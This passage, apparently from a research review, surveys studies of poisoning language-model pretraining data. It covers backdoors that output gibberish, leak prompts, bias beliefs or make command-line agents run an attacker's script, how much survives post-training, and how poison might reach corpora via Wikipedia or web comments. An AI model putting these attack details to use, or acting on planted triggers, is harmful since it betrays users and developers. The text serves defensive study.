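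For the private prompt, the team scored each reply by finding the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the reply, allowing for gaps, and dividing its length by the prompt's length. If a reply contains 40 tokens of a 50-token prompt in the right order, the score is 80%. An attacker can ask repeatedly, so the team also recorded the highest score among up to ten replies.

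Clean chatbots also sometimes reveal their prompts when asked in the right way, so Zhang and colleagues compared the backdoor with giving clean models an extraction request from earlier research. The backdoor did slightly worse than the request in the 604M model and better in the larger ones. Its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

The belief poison covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer, and the planted answers to the factual ones were always wrong. The team tested the models on ten held-out questions per comparison, so they couldn't score well just by repeating sentences from their training data. Both kinds of bias remained after DPO.

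These results don't show how much of each behaviour post-training removed, because the team published measurements only for the finished chatbots, along with a few sample outputs from the pretrained models. In those samples, a 7B model repeated a private prompt of about 50 tokens and recommended the planted printer brand over its rival. Post-training can't have weakened the gibberish behaviour much where nearly every trigger still produced it, but it could have halved the strength of a belief that still counted as persistent.

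### Smaller doses of gibberish

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack, their strongest. They trained models of all five sizes at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%, then put each through SFT and DPO. Results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%. The backdoor still clearly worked at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%.

The smallest dose that survives post-training therefore lies between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. The token count of the 250 documents in the 2025 suite falls inside that range, so the 2024 results don't show whether such a dose would survive.

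Counting documents instead of tokens makes the comparison less favourable to the attacker. Each poisoned conversation in the 2024 suite had only 256 random characters of gibberish, so a million tokens is probably two or three thousand conversations, each containing the trigger. If the number of appearances matters more than the amount of text, the smallest dose known to survive post-training is around ten times as large as 250 documents.

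### Why the jailbreak failed

Zhang and colleagues gave two explanations for the failure of the jailbreak backdoor. In the October 2024 preprint, they wrote that ordinary safety fine-tuning had overwritten it, contrary to the sleeper agents study. In the version published at ICLR 2025, they wrote that the models had never learned to produce the behaviour reliably at a poison rate of 0.1%, and that safety training was not the reason.

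The published explanation fits the sample outputs better. Before any safety training, the poisoned 7B model responded to a harmful request with useless, rambling text. After SFT and DPO, the trigger still changed the model's behaviour, but not in the way an attacker would want, as replies often broke down into incoherent text with hints of unsafe content.

Complying with a harmful request takes more skill than producing gibberish or copying a prompt, because the model has to write a coherent answer to a question it hasn't seen before. The team suggests that this backdoor may need more poison than the others, or a more capable model. It points out that the poison contained too little conversation to teach the models to chat coherently, and that their pretraining was short.

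The result is weak evidence that safety training protects against jailbreak backdoors, because there was no working backdoor to remove. It is also weak evidence that such an attack would fail on a stronger model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo both learned a jailbreak backdoor when Souly and colleagues poisoned their fine-tuning data, but both models could already hold a conversation. None of the five suites includes a model that capable that was poisoned during pretraining and then given safety training.

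Some later papers overstate the result. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning backdoors, lists jailbreaking among the effects of pretraining poison that can survive SFT and DPO. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) is more accurate, but says jailbreaks "did not persist as strongly", which suggests they persisted to some degree.

### Decay under further clean training

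Souly and colleagues studied persistence only in their smaller experiments with *Pythia* and finished chatbots, not in the 72 models of their main suite.

In one run, the *Pythia* checkpoint from step 142,000 trained on five fully poisoned batches, then on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps of the original schedule. The success rate of the language-switching backdoor fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between the 10th and 100th steps as between the 100th and 1,000th. But the learning rate was at its lowest by then, so each clean batch changed the model very little. Forgetting might well be faster earlier in training.

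The team also poisoned the checkpoint from halfway through training with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. Once the success rate was close to 100%, they trained each model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. All three backdoors weakened slowly, but at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first and was still ahead of it after 3,000 steps. A high success rate just after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. With only three runs, the team drew no conclusions about which mixtures produce lasting backdoors.

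Pretraining on clean text after the poison probably matters less in a realistic attack than in these tests, because the poison would be scattered throughout pretraining. If 250 documents are placed at random, the average stretch of clean text after the last one is 1/251 of the training data, or about a billion tokens for the 13B models. The stretch would be longer if the developer finished pretraining on specially selected text that contained no poison. Otherwise, post-training is the main step that could remove the backdoor.

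#### Harmless instructions after the poison

The order of the fine-tuning data can matter a lot. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all the poisoned examples and matching refusals first, the harmless instructions that followed gradually removed the jailbreak backdoor. After about 100,000 of these clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

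A similar amount of clean data had hardly weakened the backdoor when the team mixed it with the poison instead of adding it afterwards. The timing matters for pretraining poison because all post-training comes later. However, a backdoor from brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one whose examples recur throughout pretraining.

#### Simulated alignment

Souly and colleagues also tried training aimed more directly at the planted behaviour. In their language-switching experiments, answering in German stood in for harmful behaviour, so their "simulated alignment" data paired German questions with English answers.

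They fine-tuned two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo on this data. One had learned the backdoor from 90 poisoned examples and the other from 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. In both, 100 alignment examples were enough to bring the success rate below 30%, but adding more did not reduce it to zero.

The *Pythia* model had never learned to follow instructions, so the team first fine-tuned some copies on 52,000 ordinary instructions. They then trained copies with and without this instruction training on 2,000 alignment examples for 250 steps. The success rate fell almost to zero in both cases.

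*Conditional misalignment* (2026) summarises research by Lasnier and colleagues on models with a language-switching backdoor. In these models, the trigger acts largely through the same attention heads (parts of the model that carry information between tokens) that normally encode the output language. The paper suggests this overlap may be why backdoors are hard to remove. The overlap could equally explain why this one was easy to remove, since training that changes how a model chooses its language would also change what the trigger does.

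The researchers knew which behaviour to train against, which makes the simulation unrealistic in one important way. It's still a reasonable stand-in for a jailbreak backdoor, because developers do train against compliance with harmful requests. But it's a poor stand-in for a backdoor whose behaviour no developer would think of, such as writing verse about soup when a prompt contains the name of a village.

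Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, but they also say in an appendix that their pretraining attacks do not persist. The more cautious statement is better supported, because the backdoors they tried to remove came from short bursts of poison, and the removal data targeted a known behaviour.

### A brand preference before and after SFT

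Graf and colleagues measured the same planted preference before and after SFT, so their July 2026 suite shows how much of it SFT removed. They fine-tuned each model for two passes over unpoisoned conversations and safety examples from the data for OLMo 3.

The next table shows the increase in preference for the attacker's brand, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size. The first number in each pair is from before SFT and the second is from after. The poison consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant.

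| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | Share kept at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

At the 0.1% rate, models of every size had about the same bias after pretraining. SFT then removed more of it from the larger models, which kept less than 15%, compared with 40% for the smallest. At the two lower rates, the 1.3B model kept 18% to 21% of its bias.

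In the two largest models, a hundredfold increase in poison barely changed the bias that remained after SFT. The 1.3B model's bias was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three poisoning rates.

Each of these remaining effects comes from only 60 test comparisons and is small enough that chance could account for much of it. All six effects in the two largest models are positive, which makes a slight lasting bias plausible. But at each size, the effects for all three rates are measured against the same clean model, so if that model happened to score low, all three would look larger.

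### Less conspicuous text

Developers can easily filter out poisoned text that contains labels such as "user" and "assistant". Graf and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at the 0.1% rate with two more natural formats. One used only question and answer labels, and the other had no labels, so it read like an ordinary exchange of comments.

Before SFT, the format hardly mattered. The poison raised the preference by 17.4 to 20.7 percentage points in every format and at every size. The next table shows the increase that remained after SFT, in percentage points.

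| Model size | User and assistant labels | Question and answer labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150M | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260M | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709M | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3B | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

An attacker could replace the "user" and "assistant" labels with question and answer labels without losing much effectiveness. Text with no labels worked at least as well as the other formats in the two smallest models, but had no visible effect in the two largest. The result in the larger models is mildly reassuring, because unlabelled text is the hardest format for a developer to filter out. The team also estimated how often such comments would get into a training set.

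Some of the apparent loss may come from how the team tested the models. Before SFT, they gave each model questions in the same format as its poison, but afterwards they put all the questions in the chatbot's format. A model that showed the preference only in its poison's format would seem to lose it in this test, even if SFT had not weakened it. Testing the fine-tuned models in the original format as well would separate the effect of SFT from the effect of the format change.

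This might also help explain why beliefs seemed to last better in the 2024 suite. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison in the formats of five chatbots, which could have taught the models that the claims were true in any format. The amount of poison is a less likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues divided 100 million poisoned tokens among many comparisons, so each had no more than about 2 million, while Graf and colleagues' 1.3B model trained on 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands.

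### Why some planted behaviours last

Fine-tuning changes a model most where its output differs from the training examples. Ordinary conversations don't contain an attacker's trigger, so a model can match them perfectly and still write gibberish when the trigger appears. Clean training may therefore weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes. But safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals. A jailbreak prompt with a trigger is the same kind of request with a few extra words, so refusing can easily carry over to it.

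Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result that contrasts with the gibberish one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a jailbreak backdoor during SFT by poisoning some of the 4,500 refusals in the data. Poisoning 2% of them, about 90 examples, was enough for a success rate above 90%. Clean DPO then disabled the backdoor. In a 1.7B model, the success rate after DPO was 0% even with twice as much poison.

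The preference pairs for this DPO came from the same collection that Zhang and colleagues had used in their DPO for safety, which left the gibberish backdoor working. Similar training therefore disabled a behaviour that it directly opposed but left intact one that it did not address. DPO also barely changed the success rate of a planted command in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

Clean training appears to switch the backdoor off rather than remove it. When Sanderson and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, clean training again brought the success rate close to zero. Poisoning only the model that scores the answers had little effect. But when the SFT data had been poisoned too, poisoning the scoring model largely revived the backdoor in all except the smallest model. Some trace of the first attack had evidently survived in a form that ordinary tests would miss.

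Planted behavior can also fade when the clean data doesn't contradict it. Harmless instructions contain no refusals, yet training on 100,000 of them removed Llama's jailbreak backdoor. The SFT data in Graf and colleagues' suite probably contained little or nothing about the rival brands, but most of the planted preference still disappeared.

How firmly a model has learned the behaviour probably matters as well. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose, for illustration, that clean training halves the log-odds of the poisoned behaviour. A backdoor that works 99.99% of the time would still work 99% of the time, but a preference that holds 70% of the time would fall to about 60%, half as far above an even split.

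The gibberish backdoor was close to the first case, while the preferences Graf and colleagues studied were closer to the second. Even at the highest dose, their 1.3B model still favoured the rival brand in 28.5% of comparisons. The sleeper agents may have kept their backdoors partly because they had learned them from large amounts of malicious data.

The definition of persistence also affects which attacks seem to last. Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable effect, so a backdoor that worked almost every time and a modest shift in preference both qualified. By that definition, the 2.6 points of bias that remained in Graf and colleagues' 1.3B model could count as persistent if more tests confirmed them. Graf and colleagues instead emphasised the share of the original effect that remained, and by that measure the same model had lost 86% of its bias.

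## Whether pretraining poison survives training into a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a backdoor from pretraining can survive training into an agent that runs commands on a computer. In their strongest setting, finished 4B agents produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger. With a different kind of trigger and the same amount of poison, the figure was 10.5%.

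### Why agents raise the stakes

A command-line agent turns a request in plain English into a command, which a program then runs. A user who sees gibberish from a backdoored chatbot can ignore it, but a backdoored agent's command may do damage before anyone reads it.

The planted command in this suite downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The model only has to reproduce one fixed string, but the attacker can rewrite the script even after the developer has released the agent. The script can do whatever the agent has permission to do, which may include copying or deleting the user's files.

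The team assumes that the attacker can add text to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the developer's model, post-training data or chat format (the markers that separate a user's request from the model's reply). The backdoor therefore has to work in a chat format that the poisoned text doesn't contain.

### From web text to agent

Each model went through four stages of training, and only the first included poison:

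1. In pretraining, the model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison in the main runs.
2. In SFT, it made five passes over clean examples. Nearly half of them taught it to use a command line, mostly by pairing a request in English with the right command. The rest were general instructions and safe replies to harmful requests.
3. In DPO, it made three passes over pairs of safer and less safe answers.
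4. In reinforcement learning, it made 16 attempts at a time at each of 200 command-line tasks. The training method, GRPO, makes an attempt more likely if it scores better than the other attempts at the same task. A penalty discourages large changes to the model's behaviour.

The team then tested each model on about 1,000 triggered prompts whose topics and writing styles did not appear in the poison. Nothing ran on a real computer. A program searched each response for the planted command, and a language model rated a sample of the matches. For one trigger, it rated 98.5% of the sampled matches as working commands, and for the other, 93.7%.

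### A rare trigger and an ordinary one

The rare trigger is a string of unusual characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. An attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The team simulated this by placing the trigger in a chat message or log extract and adding that text to a harmless request.

This resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. But the trigger contains no instructions, so a filter for suspicious instructions might well miss it.

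The ordinary trigger is any file path that includes a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on the company's own machines, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the agent's release. After SFT, the 4B agents responded to the trigger in 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poison, so they had learned the general pattern.

### Showing a behaviour or stating it as a fact

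The team also compared two kinds of poison document. Demonstrations are made-up conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the planted command. Declarations are ordinary technical documents that state the connection between trigger and command as fact.

In the soup example, a demonstration would be a conversation in which a user mentions the imaginary village and the assistant answers with a verse about soup. A declaration would be a page of local history that includes the claim that assistants always answer questions about the village in verse about soup.

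Declarations worked much better than demonstrations. In 4B agents at the end of training, declarations achieved 92.7% with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for demonstrations. Declarations are also harder to filter out because they contain no chat markers.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training can easily overwrite. They think declarations teach something more like a belief. Post-training teaches the model to use a command line but never corrects that belief, so the agent acts on it.

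The team did not test this hypothesis directly. Demonstrations scored close to zero right after pretraining and averaged no more than 4% at any later stage, so there was no strong backdoor for clean training to overwrite. The models may have learned nothing from the demonstrations, or they may have learned a pattern that worked only in the poison's own chat formats. Testing the pretrained models in those formats would help distinguish the two possibilities.

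The declarations were also more varied, with 50 styles compared with 20 for the demonstrations. A related technique fine-tunes a model on documents that treat a false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that the variety of these documents was a main reason the false claims carried over to new tasks. They fine-tuned a 70B model on 40,000 such documents, along with as many ordinary web pages. After training on documents with the wrong baking temperature for cakes, for example, the model also used that temperature when it wrote software for an oven.

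That result supports the idea that a model can act on a fact it has only read about. The false claims were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity, but a made-up rule about file paths contradicts very little. However, Slocum and colleagues started with a finished assistant and did no clean post-training afterwards, so their experiment doesn't show whether such beliefs would survive it.

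Two other studies provide indirect support. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could increase or decrease a model's reward hacking. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that when 6.9B models were trained from scratch on different material about AI systems, the effects on their behaviour persisted through SFT and DPO. Neither study shows that the effects of declarations last longer than those of demonstrations.

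### Results at each stage

The next table gives results for declarations at the 0.1% rate. Each figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contained the planted command, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Final range across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
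| Ordinary | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| Ordinary | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% |
| Rare | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

The backdoor survived consistently only in the 4B models with the ordinary trigger. In the smallest models, it was substantial with some seeds and almost absent with others.

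DPO changed little, perhaps because its preference pairs concern harmful requests, while requests containing the trigger look harmless. Reinforcement learning slightly weakened the rare-trigger backdoor but did not change the ordinary one in the 4B models. The planted command solves none of the 200 tasks, so there was no reason for this training to strengthen it.

Reinforcement learning can make a backdoor much stronger if the planted behaviour earns a reward. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) poisoned the SFT data of two agents so that they would consult a tool under the attacker's control. The tool always gave correct answers, so consulting it raised the agent's score. The agents used it at most 0.2% of the time after SFT. Clean reinforcement learning raised this to 40% to 98% on inputs like those in training, and 13% to 30% on others.

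### Why a test after pretraining can miss the backdoor

Hu and colleagues attribute the low scores after pretraining to the agent's chat format, which the models learn only in SFT.

One seed accounts for almost all of the 30.2% average that makes the 4B models with the ordinary trigger look like an exception. The model from that seed scored 85.0% after pretraining, while the other two scored about 1% and 4%. After SFT, all three scored above 83%. A developer who tested the two low-scoring models with the right trigger before SFT could still have concluded that the poison had barely worked.

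Zhang's result shows that a test after SFT can come too early as well. Developers therefore need to test the finished agent.

### What a Pass@32 of 92.7% means

All the success rates above are Pass@32 figures, which can be high even when most single attempts fail. If every prompt has the same chance *p* of success on each independent attempt, then

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>32</sup>.

Setting Pass@32 to 0.927 gives (1 − *p*)<sup>32</sup> = 0.073, so *p* is about 8%. This is the lowest average single-attempt rate that fits the result, because a given Pass@32 requires a higher average when some prompts work better than others. For example, a Pass@32 of 50% requires an average rate of only 2.1% if all prompts are alike, but 50% if half the prompts always work and the other half never do.

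The true average could therefore have been anywhere from about 8% upwards. The Pass@1 results at the end of training give the actual averages for single responses:

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, Pass@1 | Rare trigger, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 50.9% | 1.8% |

In a single attempt, a 4B agent would thus produce the planted command about half the time with the ordinary trigger and about one time in 56 with the rare trigger. These rates differ about 28-fold, but the Pass@32 rates differ only ninefold.

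Pass@32 is measured by repeating the same prompt, but an agent in use would encounter the trigger in many different requests. At a single-attempt success rate of 1.8%, the chance of at least one success in 32 unrelated requests is about 44%, far above the measured Pass@32 of 10.5%. The rare trigger could therefore be more useful to a patient attacker than its Pass@32 suggests.

### Controls and ordinary abilities

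After post-training, neither the poisoned models nor the clean ones produced the planted command on any of 300 ordinary command-line requests. The command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts from the rare-trigger test when the trigger was removed or replaced by a neutral code.

Poisoning did not noticeably affect the models' abilities. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. At the end of training, the poisoned models got the first token of the agent's command right 67.2% of the time and the clean one 64.6%. The whole command matched the reference answer 11.5% of the time for the poisoned models and 11.9% for the clean one.

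The controls are less complete for the ordinary trigger, because its test prompts ask the agent to set up machines or software, which people commonly do by downloading and running a script. For the rare trigger, the team used tasks such as inspecting files and removed any request to download or install something, since such a request might elicit the planted command by itself.

Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers. The team could have checked this by giving the agents the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, but it reports no such test. It did rule out the trigger's position as an explanation, because the 4B agents still scored 12.5% when the rare trigger was inside the request instead of in the added text.

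### Smaller doses

The team trained two more 4B models with declarations and the rare trigger at lower poisoning rates to see how little poison is enough. The table shows Pass@32 at the end of training for both trigger positions.

| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | Trigger in added text | Trigger inside the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
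| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 1.7% |

At the lowest dose, 1.4% means the command appeared at least once on 14 of 1,000 prompts, but in only about 0.07% of individual responses. The same model never produced it on these tasks without the trigger, so a weak backdoor probably survived.

Each row is a single training run, and the results don't fall steadily as the dose decreases. Hu and colleagues attribute this to chance. The lowest dose did better than the middle one for both trigger positions, which suggests the noise comes from differences between training runs rather than from the choice of test prompts.

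The 20.0% in the first row is also a misleading starting point, because it comes from the most strongly affected of the three 4B models at that dose. The three models averaged 10.5%. The drop to 0.8% is 25-fold from 20.0%, 13-fold from the average, and less than fivefold from the least affected model.

Another single run makes the relationship between dose and effect look even less certain. A 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents scored 20.8% with the rare trigger. The three 1.7B models trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents scored at most 9.4%. Shorter training or chance might explain the difference, but one run isn't enough to tell which.

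The team hardly tested smaller doses of its strongest attack. For 4B models with the ordinary trigger, it tried only two doses, 250 documents, which had no effect, and the full dose of about 500,000. The number needed for a dangerous backdoor could lie almost anywhere between those two numbers.

### Limits of the experiment

The planted behaviour is to output one fixed command, which a model can memorise. Hu and colleagues do not know whether behaviour that depends on the situation would last as well. Their main worry is a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits. That would be harder to detect than a fixed command, but probably also harder to plant.

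The largest model has 4B parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The pipeline also leaves out midtraining, a stage many developers now add after pretraining to train the model on a larger share of high-quality text. Midtraining could weaken the backdoor if the selected text is clean, but if poison gets through the selection, the model would train on it more heavily.

These agents are also much simpler than commercial ones. They write one command per request and were trained on only 200 tasks in the last stage, so the experiment provides little evidence about long sessions or much longer reinforcement learning.

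A developer who suspects a backdoor could also try to remove it without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes a method in which the defender plants a second, known backdoor in an agent and then trains it away, hoping the original one disappears too. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it away removed almost all the rest. But all the original backdoors came from fine-tuning, and one learned throughout pretraining might be harder to remove.

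### Checking commands before they run

Hu and colleagues argue that filtering the pretraining data can't be the only defence. A filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and declarations with an ordinary trigger contain no chat markers or strange strings to detect. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger is.

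A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and set tight permissions to limit what its commands can do. The system can also allow only approved commands, ask the user to confirm risky ones, or have another model screen them. The team did not test any of these measures on its backdoored agents.

Human confirmation looks like a weak safeguard in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one such request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

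A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so many users don't see the requests. Anthropic says its automatic check reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as high-maintenance because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

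None of these figures come from backdoored agents, and automatic checks have done badly in some studies of such agents. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) reports that four models designed to screen for harmful behaviour failed to stop backdoored agents from leaking confidential information. In Zhang's experiments, only 4.5% of the cases a language-model auditor flagged were real, even after the auditor's instructions were refined.

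A command that downloads and runs an unknown script should be easier to recognise than a leak hidden in a normal-looking action. But many legitimate programs install themselves the same way, so blocking every such command would stop agents from doing useful work. With the ordinary trigger, the user may also have just asked to install something, which would make the planted command look reasonable. Allowing downloads only from addresses the developer trusts would have a better chance of stopping the planted command.

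## Whether planted text reaches a pretraining corpus

In these suites, the poison was mixed directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish text and hope it ends up in the training data. A crawler (a program that downloads web pages) has to visit the page while the text is still on it. Another program then extracts the readable text, and filters discard most of the pages. Some developers also have a language model rewrite what remains. Poison can be lost at any of these steps, so a success rate from a suite only applies to an attacker whose poison got through all of them.

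Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add documents up to a fixed share of the data. To argue that poisoning 0.1% of the data was practical, they relied on an earlier estimate of how much of Wikipedia an outsider could alter.

### Wikipedia snapshots

The estimate comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, which developers use for training. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the article first, the bad edit stays in that copy permanently.

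The researchers used 18 months of public edit history, rather than making edits themselves, to work out how long bad edits last and how closely an outsider could predict when the program would copy an article. They estimated conservatively that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the copy.

Later papers quote 6.5% as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could modify. But the estimate assumes one edit per article, so an attacker would have to vandalise every article around the same snapshot for it to include modified versions of 6.5% of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably prevent this.

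Zhang and colleagues multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of the OLMo training data, which they give as 4.3%:

0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028, or about 0.28% (the paper prints 0.27%).

This is almost three times the suite's 0.1% dose, but the calculation has two weaknesses. The 6.5% counts articles and the dose counts tokens, so the calculation assumes that the attacker replaces the entire text of each article. The 4.3% also looks too high. English Wikipedia has only a few billion tokens, and 4.3% of Dolma's roughly three trillion would be about 130 billion. If Wikipedia supplies four billion, its share is about 0.13%, and multiplying that by 6.5% gives about 0.009%. That is less than a tenth of the 0.1% dose, though still above the 0.001% at which the gibberish backdoor survived post-training.

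These shares matter less if an attack needs a fixed number of documents. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 edits into a snapshot would take about 3,850 attempts, and vandalism on that scale would be very noticeable.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or delaying the release of each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The rest of the web is harder to protect because it has no comparable body of editors.

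### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated how often a comment posted by a stranger on an ordinary page would reach a training corpus. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page open to comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

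Each probability applies only to pages that got through the previous step, so the multiplication is valid even if the steps are related.

The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments in the archived pages with short planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering programs used for Dolma 3. The table shows what would happen to a million pages.

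| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

The last three rows multiply to 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5%. The full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference.

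The filters evaluate whole pages, so most of the losses have little to do with the poison. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed all three filters, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with planted ones. Having a language model repeatedly revise the planted comments using feedback from the filters did not significantly improve the pass rate.

The 0.13% is a share of pages, so it isn't comparable with the poison rates in the suites, which are shares of tokens. If an average page has 1,000 tokens and a planted comment has 50, poisoning 0.13% of pages gives a poison rate of 0.0065%.

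### What 250 surviving comments would take

At this rate, getting the 250 documents from the 2025 result into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts on average (250/0.0013). Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automation.

Most of these attempts would be on pages where nobody can post comments. On pages with comments, a planted comment would reach the corpus about 4% of the time (71.9% × 5.5%), so the attacker would need to place only about 6,300 comments.

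However, the estimate leaves out several obstacles that would raise the number:

- A page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. An appendix to the paper reports that only about 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without an account. The sample for that figure doesn't match the one in the main text, but if the figure is right, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03% and 250 documents would take some 820,000 attempts.
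- The team tested posting only on its own simulated sites, to avoid harming real ones. The estimate therefore ignores moderators, spam filters and limits on how often someone can post.
- A crawler has to return to the page after the comment appears and before anyone deletes it. The calculation takes this for granted.
- The figure is an average and says little about how much results would vary. Real attempts are not independent, because a spam filter that recognises one planted comment may block the rest of the campaign too.

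The estimate also depends on the filters for one open dataset. Companies that train the leading models may crawl and filter differently.

It's also doubtful whether 250 comments would be enough. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments of 50 tokens would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents, and unrelated material would surround it. The smallest dose in Graf and colleagues' own suite was equivalent to about 520 comments. It raised the 65M model's preference for a brand by three percentage points before post-training, which is far from a working backdoor.

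### What extraction and filters remove

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but that text doesn't get through extraction. Common Crawl stores a page before its advertisements load. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but usually in separate frames that text extraction can't read. The little text that did appear came from the advertising networks or stray code, not from advertisers.

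Filters are much less effective against text that reads normally. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed bad material to crawlers. One service generates prose and computer code with deliberate errors. They checked a sample of the code by hand and found defects in 66.5% of it. A public filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the checked samples it kept, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely reduced the share of defective code.

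For the service's prose, the results depended on the pipeline:

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with deliberate errors | 13.0% kept | 50.8% kept | 0.1% kept |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% kept | 55.3% kept | 0.2% kept |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% kept | 15.3% kept | 0.2% kept |

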